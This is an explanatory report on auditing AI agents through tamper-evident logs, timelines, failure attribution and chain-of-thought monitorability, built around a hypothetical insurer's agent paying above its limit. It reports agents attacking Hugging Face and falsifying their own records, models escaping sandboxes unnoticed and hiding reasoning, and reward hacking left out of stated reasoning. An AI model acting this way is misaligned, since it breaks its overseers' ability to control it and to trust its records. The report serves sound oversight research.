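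This also helps date the late approval. If the approval is missing from the log that matches Monday's fingerprint but present in the one that matches Wednesday's, the insurer added it between those two times, whatever date it bears. If it is in Monday's log, it existed before the witness received Monday's fingerprint, but perhaps not by 09:50. With one fingerprint a day at midnight, the insurer would have about 14 hours after the 09:58 payment to add an approval and backdate it. Sending a fingerprint to the payment vendor with each request would eliminate most of that time, because the vendor would hold evidence of what the log contained just before the money left.

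A dishonest owner could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the regulator and the other to the customer. Each version would be consistent and correctly signed. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors compare the fingerprints they have received, or that the owner publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines regularly record fingerprints of each other's logs, so that rewriting one log would leave a mismatch in another. This works against the insurer only if someone else owns some of the machines.

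### What a public blockchain adds

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine most of these methods in a recorder for agents. Each record covers the action the model proposed, the rule checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also identifies the documents and software involved, and any agent that delegated the task. The recorder links the records in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100. It then combines each tree's root, Mₜ, with the previous result:

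Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The recorder publishes the fingerprint Rₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. This is called anchoring. The records stay with the company, which can encrypt them and give an auditor keys to only the relevant records.

In tests with simulated agent activity, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took far longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the software had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. The researchers measured the computing work needed for each transaction and, using assumed fees, estimated that anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

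Anchoring the insurer's 320,000 monthly spans in batches of 100 would cost about $7 a month on the cheaper network. A span arrives roughly every eight seconds, so each batch would take about 13 minutes to fill, and the insurer could still rewrite the spans in it during that time. Batches of ten would cut this to about 80 seconds and raise the cost to about $73 a month.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tried four kinds of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone revealed every reordering, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last record because no later record contained that record's fingerprint. Adding Merkle trees revealed these too. Only anchoring exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log. The perfect scores on edits, deletions and reorderings without anchoring are therefore probably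 weak evidence that these methods would catch a company that can recalculate the whole log, since a fully rewritten log is also a second consistent version.

Anchoring is one of several ways to commit to a fingerprint, and the best choice depends on whom the parties already trust. The table applies four of these methods to the insurer. A trusted timestamp is a signed statement from an outside authority that it received a fingerprint at a certain time. A transparency log is a public Merkle log that somebody else runs.

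| Method | What it adds | What the auditor must trust | What the insurer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Links the log to the insurer's key | The insurer | Sign a rewritten log at any time |
| Trusted timestamp | Shows that the fingerprint existed by a certain time | The timestamping authority | Timestamp two versions and show only one |
| Transparency log | Puts the fingerprint on a list that others can check | The log's operator, or witnesses who check it | Delay publishing |
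| Public blockchain | Provides such a list without one agreed operator | The network's survival, and the identity of the insurer's account | Delay publishing, or use a second account the auditor doesn't know about |

A blockchain therefore helps most when two companies are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that write-once storage and a hash chain are enough for internal audits, and that a timestamp or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. One of those would probably be enough for the insurer's auditor. An anchor also cannot restore lost records. If the insurer loses its only copy of the log, the blockchain still shows that the log existed, but nobody can recover its contents.

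### A sealed record can still be false

All of these methods protect a record only after the software has written and sealed it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with aider, a coding agent. They gave it a hash-chained log and made its harness, the software that runs the agent and keeps the log, write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The chain passed every check in all 28 runs.

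Reading the records carefully did not reliably reveal alterations. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and asked language models and people whether records had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Twenty people, with three reading each record and deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

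Comparing the record with a second one worked far better. The researchers made the second record by logging the traffic between the harness and the model from outside the harness. In the main test, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also showed that SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, had left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. The researchers had not planted this fault, which arose because SWE-agent's harness rejected some replies without saving the reply or the rejection.

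*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a log sealed by its own author cannot establish a claim such as "every payment had approval". Suppose the agent made 2,000 large payments in a month, all approved. If it had also made one unapproved payment that the software never logged, the insurer's log would be identical, as would its signatures and the fingerprints its witness holds. Any test that uses only these records must give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot safely confirm the claim in either.

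The proof does not apply if the auditor also uses an independent record that would show the extra payment, such as the vendor's list. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the receiving service produce this evidence automatically. The vendor would sign a receipt for each request, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it to a public log with outside witnesses. If the vendor was honest and took part, neither the agent nor the company running it could remove the receipt undetected.

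A signature is also weak evidence of which model ran. Beshane's prototype signs whatever model name the calling software supplies, without checking it. If the insurer's software recorded the wrong version, the record would still pass the signature check.

### What secure hardware can add

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the program as it loads and signs that fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer controls or certifies. An auditor who has the program's published code can compare its fingerprint with the signed one to confirm that the insurer ran that exact version.

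Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the component that handles an agent's tool calls in this way, though they have not built it. Currently, an auditor has to trust that the insurer never switched off recording or altered the software. With attestation, the auditor could check that the payment gate was running the published code, which writes a record before every payment. Other projects use secure hardware for the log itself. HardLog, for instance, sends important system events to a separate circuit board as they occur, so an intruder on the main machine cannot erase them.

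The auditor still has to trust the manufacturer and its keys. Researchers have extracted secrets from isolated areas by measuring side effects such as timing. The published code could also contain a bug that writes false approvals, and the hardware would still correctly attest that this code was running. The insurer could restart the program with an older copy of the log unless something outside the machine, such as a witness, kept track of the latest version.

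Attestation could show which model ran if the isolated program checked a fingerprint of the model's files before using them. But the insurer's agent calls a model run by an outside provider, which would have to use hardware that supports attestation and attach the evidence to each answer. Without that evidence, the auditor has only the model name the provider returned.

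## Reconstructing what happened and who was responsible

Once the auditor knows which records are missing and which ones somebody could have altered, they have to assemble the rest into an account of the 4,200-euro payment. The account has to cover the order of events, how one led to another, and who had authority for each step.

### Building the timeline

The auditor first chooses a time window that opens before the payment and closes well after it. Suppose the customer filed the claim at 09:31 on a Monday, the agent paid at 09:58, and an approval dated 09:50 first appeared in the file on Wednesday. The window for events runs from Monday morning to Wednesday night. For questions of authority, the auditor needs a much longer window that goes back to 3 March, when the insurer released this version of the agent. The auditor should immediately ask the insurer to preserve the records from both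 periods.

Next, the auditor joins the records by their identifiers. The auditor uses trace identifier 9b07 to find the agent's spans, claim number 31877 to find the claims database entries and the approval file, and the vendor's reference number to find the bank transfer. Each join requires a record that contains both identifiers, such as a payment entry with the claim number and the vendor's reference. Without one, the auditor can match records by amount and time but should label the match as probable.

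Sorting the joined records by time can give the wrong order, because different machines' clocks rarely agree. However, an exchange of messages limits how far apart two clocks can be, since neither side can receive a message before the other sends it. Let d be the number of seconds by which the vendor's clock is ahead of the insurer's. Then

vendor's reply time − insurer's receipt time ≤ d ≤ vendor's receipt time − insurer's sending time

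The insurer's trace shows the payment request leaving at 09:58:03.0 and the reply arriving at 09:58:05.2. The vendor's log shows the request arriving at 09:57:42.1 and the reply leaving at 09:57:43.9. So d lies between −21.3 and −20.9 seconds, and the vendor's clock is about 21 seconds behind the insurer's. Without this correction, the vendor would seem to have received the request before the agent had started work on the claim. This method cannot check the 09:50 approval time, because a person typed it.

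| Time (insurer's clock) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 09:31:20 | Claim arrives with a builder's quote for 4,200 euros | Website log |
| 09:49:05 | Manager 17 opens the claim | Access log of the claims system |
| "09:50" | Manager 17 approves 4,200 euros | Entry that first appeared on Wednesday |
| 09:57:50.0 | Claims agent starts work | Trace 9b07 |
| 09:57:53.1 to 09:57:59.2 | Second agent estimates the damage at 4,200 euros | Trace for the times, claims database for the amount |
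| 09:57:59.2 to 09:58:03.0 | Claims agent decides to pay; no record of an approval check | Trace |
| 09:58:03.0 to 09:58:05.2 | Claims agent sends the request and receives "accepted" | Trace |
| About 09:58:03.2 | Vendor receives a request for 4,200 euros | Vendor's log, corrected |
| 11:20 | Money reaches the customer | Bank |

The missing approval check has its own place in the table, so that a reader doesn't take the timeline for a complete one.

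The order of events does not show which event caused another. A parent identifier shows that one step called another, and labels like AgentLoupe's can connect a file to the model call that produced it. But Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did, not what it relied on. The builder's quote and the second agent's estimate are both 4,200 euros, so the amount alone doesn't show which one the claims agent used.

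An auditor who fills such a gap with an assumption has to be careful not to count that assumption later as evidence. *TraceCompiler* (2026) describes an example. The researchers' logs masked the login tokens connecting one call to another, so they replayed the calls to recover the missing values. For each masked slot, the replay preferred a token from the same application's login. The rule they were testing also assigned tokens to the same application's login, and they acknowledge that the replay was therefore not an independent check on the rule.

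### Two accounts of the approval

Two accounts fit every row of the table. In one, manager 17 read the quote on Monday, approved the payment at 09:50 in a telephone call to a colleague, and entered the approval on Wednesday. In the other, the manager opened the claim, made no decision, and wrote the entry on Wednesday after hearing about the dispute. This difficulty is common, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even a complete record does not establish why a run failed, because one trace may support several causal explanations.

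The auditor should write down both accounts and work out how the evidence would differ between them. A call at 09:50 would probably appear in the telephone system's records, and the colleague could confirm it. The amount can sometimes help too. If the builder had quoted 3,900 euros and the second agent had raised the figure to 4,200 at 09:57:59, it would be hard to explain how anyone had approved 4,200 eight minutes earlier. If both figures were 4,200, the amount would not help the auditor choose between the accounts.

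Under either account, the file contained no approval when the money left, unless someone had removed an earlier entry. A working check against the file would therefore have stopped the payment, so the auditor can report that the control failed even if nobody can determine whether the manager had approved the payment.

### Who acted, who authorised and who is liable

The auditor traces authority by following the payment from the customer through the two agents to the vendor, asking at each point who had permitted the action and up to what limit.

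| Party | What it did | Source of its authority | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Filed the claim | Insurance policy | The policy's cover |
| Claims agent | Requested the payment | Release approval, signed by the head of claims | 1,000 euros without a manager's approval |
| Second agent | Estimated the damage | Task from the claims agent | No power to pay |
| Manager 17 | May have approved the payment | The insurer's list of approvers | 5,000 euros |
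| Vendor | Sent the money | Contract with the insurer | 50,000 euros |

The claims agent was able to pay 4,200 euros because the vendor accepted requests up to 50,000, but the agent was not authorized to make that payment alone.

Traces alone rarely contain enough information to fill in such a table. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the system selected the add-on during the run. They also warn that an agent serving several users from shared storage may reuse one user's material in another user's task, even without an attacker. The insurer's agent could pick up an approval for a different claim this way, so the auditor should check the claim number on every approval.

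The component that acted, the person who authorised the action and the party that is legally liable may all be different. The trace shows that the claims agent sent the request. It does not identify who approved the payment, because the software did not record an authenticated approver. Legal liability depends on contracts, statutes and the conduct of people who never appear in the trace. The insurer itself would probably have to answer to the customer and the regulator, as Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot. It could then try to recover money from the vendor or the agent's developer if a contract allowed it.

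### How well readers find the faulty step

An auditor can read a trace of eight spans in full. Other agents take hundreds of steps on a single task, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the point where a run went wrong.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, an early dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts marked the decisive error in each failure, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They each spent 23 to 31 hours and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models then searched each log for the error by reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. At best, they named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *A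 Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a reader may blame the right agent for the wrong step because an agent can act many times in a run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared also identified agents more accurately than steps.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used records closer to those an auditor would receive. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 OpenTelemetry traces, and models had to give both the type and the location of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) later tested an older model, GPT-4o, on 143 of the traces, and GPT-4o never picked the exact step. Always guessing the middle step would have been right for 10%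 of the information-retrieval traces and 3% of the coding traces.

Scores were higher in 2026 but varied widely. *TrajAudit* (2026) tested its method on coding runs of moderate length. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected much longer runs, in which a median of 48 steps followed the decisive error. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested six leading models on software engineering and computer use.

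| Source | Test runs | What the reader had to find | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TrajAudit* | 102 coding runs, 52 steps on average | Earliest decisive error | 55.9% exact, 70.6% within three steps |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 1,140 failed runs, 156 steps on average | Earliest decisive error that nobody repaired | 24.1% exact, 37.4% within five steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | 1,423 runs, some successful | First mistake, judged on what the agent knew at the time | 26.8% for software, 32.3% for computer use |

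The differences partly reflect the choice of model and the length of the runs. *TrajAudit* got its best score with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the LongRCA result comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A model can also find the right step but give the wrong explanation. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the explanation was correct in only 45.9% of cases. Training seems to help. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained for the task, located mistakes better than the six large models.

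People disagree about the faulty step too. When two annotators labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs of labels were more than 20 steps apart. They agreed more often (66.1%) on which role in the system was responsible. The best automated method named the right role in 51.1% of runs, but always naming the most common role in each group of tasks would have scored 40.3%. Rahman and colleagues report better agreement on the step, with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

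Some of the disagreement arises because "the faulty step" can be defined in more than one way. Suppose an agent misreads a damage report at step 3, skips a check at step 6 that would have caught the error, and makes an irreversible payment at step 8. The first mistake is at step 3. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails, which here is step 8. An auditor should choose a definition before asking a person or a machine to find the faulty step.

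Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, located the faulty step by experiment. They restarted the agent from many points along each of 47 failed coding runs and counted how often it then succeeded. A sharp fall in the success rate shows where the run went wrong. Each run needed an average of 331 restarts. Four language models also read the runs to identify the faulty step, but only seven of their 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. At 66% of the steps they blamed, the agent's chance of success did not fall at all. Restarting the agent at the measured point raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, whereas restarting at a step a model had blamed did not help.

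The experiment has its own uncertainties. The researchers could rebuild only 74% of the runs they tried, and they confirmed both ends of the largest fall with extra restarts in only 13 of the 47. A human annotator was somewhat better than the models at leaving successful runs alone, flagging one in ten, compared with eight in ten for the two newest models. But when the researchers tested ten of the annotator's labels, the chance of success had not fallen at five of them.

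Agreement between models is not much reassurance either. In the same study, two models from the GPT-6 family chose the same step in 52 of 57 runs, probably because they are so similar, while three less closely related models all agreed in only three runs. In *ReCast* (2026), models from three companies voted unanimously on 766 of 1,496 failed runs, and the researchers sent 384 of the others for manual review.

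### Checking a stated rule

All of these tests concern runs that failed at their task. The 4,200-euro run succeeded, because the customer was paid. Restarting it would therefore probably show no drop in the success rate at the step where the agent skipped the approval. Rahman and colleagues also found runs that counted as solved even though the agent had deleted data or fabricated a result.

Auditors usually do better to ask whether the run met a stated requirement. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues built Sauron for this (*Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, 2026). One model searches the trace and the final system state for evidence on each requirement. A separate checker then compares every claim with the original record, and Sauron accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it. In one example, a report gave a customer's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data in the trace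 showed $1,832.48.

The researchers tested Sauron on 2,586 requirements that people had already judged. It found 97% of the unmet ones, and 94% of its flags were correct. In another test, on 637 pairs of runs, it caught 97% of the planted faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. These results are far better than those for finding the faulty step, although a planted fault may be easier to spot than a natural one. If Sauron runs out of time before reaching a verdict, it marks the requirement as unmet. An auditor would need a separate "undecidable" verdict for those cases.

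### Correcting for an automated reader's errors

About 30% of the requirements in Sauron's first test were unmet. Breaches at the insurer are presumably much rarer, so a larger share of flags there would be false. If only 1% of cases were true failures, and a reader caught 97% of them but wrongly flagged 2% of the other cases, about two-thirds of its flags would be false.

The auditor can correct the overall count if the reader's error rates are known. Let f be the share of cases it flags, s the share of true failures it catches, c the share of sound cases it clears, and π the true failure rate. The flags consist of true failures that the reader caught and sound cases that it failed to clear:

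f = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. Suppose a reader flags 3% of the month's 40,000 claims, catches 90% of true failures and clears 98% of sound cases. The true rate is then

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) ≈ 1.1%

or about 455 claims. The reader has flagged 1,200 claims, of which about 409 are true failures and 791 are false alarms. It has also missed about 45 failures.

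The estimate is very sensitive to c. If the reader clears 97% of sound cases instead of 98%, the formula gives a true rate of zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. If it clears 99%, the rate is 2.2%. To measure a clearance rate of 98% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the auditor would need to test the reader on about 3,000 sound cases. These should come from the insurer's own claims, and the auditor should repeat the test if either of them changes the model that does the reading.

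The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which flags are right, so a person still has to check each one before the auditor makes a finding about it. The auditor should also check a random sample of the claims the reader did not flag. If all 299 claims in a sample were sound, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the unflagged claims were failures. But 1% of the 38,800 unflagged claims is 388, nearly as many failures as the reader caught.

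### When only the text survives

An auditor may have no trace to read, for example because someone copied an agent's output into a letter and the logs no longer exist. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes a method called implicit execution tracing that can partly show which agent wrote which passage. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes its odds of choosing one word over another. Readers won't notice this, but an auditor who holds the keys can score short stretches of text against each key and look for the points where the best match changes.

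Nian and colleagues tested the method on teams of four to six agents. It attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, to the right agent. The passages it marked out overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the share of tokens attributed to the right agent fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. That was still better than other methods, which reached at most 4.2%, but attributions that are wrong more than three-quarters of the time can hardly support a finding against anyone.

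The method works only if the developers built the signals in beforehand, and it needs a reasonable amount of text. If the insurer had used it, an auditor might have been able to tell from the letter to the customer that the second agent wrote the paragraph about the damage. An amount such as "4,200" is too short to carry a useful signal. The recovered passages show their order in the final text but not how the agents communicated. The method also cannot check a rule or repair an altered record.

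### METR's investigation at OpenAI

A much larger reconstruction took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity test that July, OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, with some small-scale success. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account from METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

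The investigators received two main sets of records. One was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, which they reduced to more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and visible reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for anything else.

The investigators received this evidence in stages. They began the first visit with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI then added about 200, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later traced six of the same 15, and its larger check confirmed that most of the activity was missing.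 It then supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler and broader search.

Using the new set, the investigators checked another sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely or certain author for six more, leaving one with no identified author. In audit sampling, one failure in 100 is just enough to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of messages came from agents outside the set. The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, like the insurer's log and the vendor's list of payments.

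The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators therefore searched for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each one from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. However, the test favoured stretches with many known times, and the worst prediction was about nine hours off. The estimates were also within a few minutes of the exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions.

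Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They searched the full set for 12 kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, while the investigators checked selected passages by hand. The reading agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

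The investigators still found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Nearly all the others in the incident were instances of an unreleased research model. The investigators could follow the attack from the first message on the main board to the point where Hugging Face cut off access, and they traced several discoveries to particular agents. The counts are less certain than the sequence because they came largely from automated readers. Correcting them would require a hand-checked sample like the one described above.

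The investigators also did not know why many agents had stopped at the same moment on 12 July. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. The copy of the main board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained access that could have let them change the board. The investigators thought significant changes were unlikely, but they could not rule out those changes or falsified records too subtle for them to detect.

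The terms of the work also limited what the investigators could find. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledges that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. An auditor working to the accounting standards would want to know this before relying on the report.

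The transcripts could show which agents did what, but the investigation did not assess who at OpenAI was responsible for the failed safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

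## Finding out why the system acted

The timeline of the disputed payment shows that the claims agent requested 4,200 euros at 09:58 with no recorded check for an approval. The insurer will also want to know why the agent did this, partly to judge whether it could happen again. METR's investigation at OpenAI left a similar question open.

"Why did the agent pay?" can mean four different things, and a trace is much more useful for some of them than for others.

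| Question | In the disputed case | What a trace can show |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | Would the agent still have paid if one document had been different? | Which inputs the agent had, but not which of them made a difference |
| Which rule did the system apply? | Did anything compare 4,200 euros with the 1,000-euro limit? | The answer, if the software that made the comparison recorded it |
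| What reasons did the model state? | Did the model mention the approval rule before paying? | The text, if the provider returned it and the insurer stored it |
| What caused the output? | What happened inside the model between reading the claim and requesting the payment? | Nothing directly |

If a gate in ordinary software applied the rule and allowed the payment, the gate's record and code explain the decision completely. But if the rule existed only as a sentence in the agent's prompt, no component applied it in a way that anyone can check, so the auditor has to examine the model.

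Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can measure and alter its internal activity. The insurer can't do this because it calls its model over the internet and has no access to the weights. For most audits, this limitation matters less than it might seem. If the insurer learns that a misleading document led to the payment, it can remove the document without knowing how the model processed it.

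### Visible reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An auditor might start with this visible reasoning, also called the chain of thought, to find out why the agent paid. Whether the auditor can rely on it is part of the wider question of monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

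*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates three properties of visible reasoning. The reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, has good coverage if it contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its output, and is faithful if it reflects the reasoning the model used. Suppose the claims agent wrote, "The estimate matches the builder's quote, so pay 4,200 euros." That sentence is legible, but it doesn't show whether the agent also relied on something it left out, or whether the match influenced the payment.

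Even so, the text can be useful. If the agent had written, "There is no approval on file, but the customer has waited long enough," the auditor would know that the missing approval had come up before the payment. The auditor could also check the statement against the record, which shows that the claim was 27 minutes old. The auditor can learn much less from the absence of a reason. A model hardly needs to write out its reasoning to compare 4,200 with 1,000, so the agent could have considered the limit, or ignored it, without mentioning it.

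### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers test faithfulness by changing an input and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions the change. In the usual version, they give a model multiple-choice questions and record its answers. They then ask the same questions with a hint added, such as a note that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The measure of faithfulness is then

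share of faithful cases = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

The researchers also have to allow for answers that would have switched anyway, because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so an auditor shouldn't treat detail as a sign of honesty. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

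A model can easily leave a hint that gives away the answer out of its visible reasoning, because using the hint takes no work. METR repeated the test later that year with hints that a model could use only by working something out, and found that the reasoning then nearly always showed the model using them. Visible reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a simple choice, such as skipping an approval.

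These figures come from models that have since been replaced, and cannot be applied to the insurer's model. An auditor who wants to rely on visible reasoning would need a test of the version the insurer uses, preferably with insurance claims instead of exam questions.

### Why this evidence may get weaker

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that readable reasoning might depend on how companies trained their models at the time. More reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could move the reasoning away from ordinary language. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could make it less faithful to how the model actually reached its answer. Even rewarding only the final answer might have this effect, because the same parts of the model help produce the reasoning and the answer.

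Recent measurements suggest that some of this is happening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI's Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well models can solve problems without writing out any reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Both abilities could make visible reasoning less informative. They found that the first improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their architecture. The second can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models generated. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

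AISI reached a similar conclusion from its tests of new models before release. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation were likely to change. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

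AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a general audience, and 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

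In another test, AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. One of the models was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the most weakly protected sandbox, it escaped without an alert in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

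An auditor whose trace contains no reasoning is in much the same position as that monitor, though the auditor has more time and can consult other records, such as the vendor's list of payments. Even so, the sandbox results are a good reason not to assume that a harmful action will look suspicious in a list of tool calls.

### When the provider keeps the reasoning

The insurer's trace may lack the reasoning because the provider never sent it. In 2025, OpenAI's developer interface did not return the raw reasoning of its main reasoning models and offered summaries instead. Anthropic returned summaries for its Claude 4 models, and Google did the same for Gemini 2.5. Providers have given several reasons, including the risk that competitors would train models on the text. Companies that run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can store all of its reasoning.

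Providers charge for the full reasoning even if they return only a summary, so a trace can record that the model produced 1,900 tokens of reasoning before the payment without containing any of them. What providers return also differs between models and changes over time. The auditor should ask for the provider's documentation as it stood on the day of the payment, and for the setting the insurer used, because the provider may return a summary only if asked.

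A summary is weaker evidence because a second model usually writes it, and that model can leave out the one sentence an auditor needs or add something that wasn't in the original reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reran part of a security incident at AISI many times. When they used summarised reasoning, 15% to 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue with the task. They believe the refusals came from the model that wrote the summaries. An auditor with only the summary might easily conclude that the agent had objected to the task and then carried on.

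*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators show a problem, the earliest one in the chain marks where monitoring first failed. An auditor could save some effort by checking the conditions in the same order. If the insurer never received the agent's reasoning, for example, the auditor can skip checking whether it was faithful and investigate the cause another way.

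### Running the claim again

The other way is replay, which means running the recorded claim again. Replaying it unchanged shows whether the records are good enough to reproduce the behaviour, and the auditor can also change one input to test whether it made a difference.

For either kind, the insurer must have kept its records of the configuration and the run, including the text of every retrieved document and the result of every tool call. The prompt must be complete, including any date or time the software inserted, and the documents must be in the order the model received them. The same model version must also still be available, from the provider or as a copy of its weights.

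The software that connects these parts also matters, because a new version might shorten long documents differently. The tools must return their recorded results during the replay. Otherwise the agent would read the current version of the customer's file and might pay the customer a second time.

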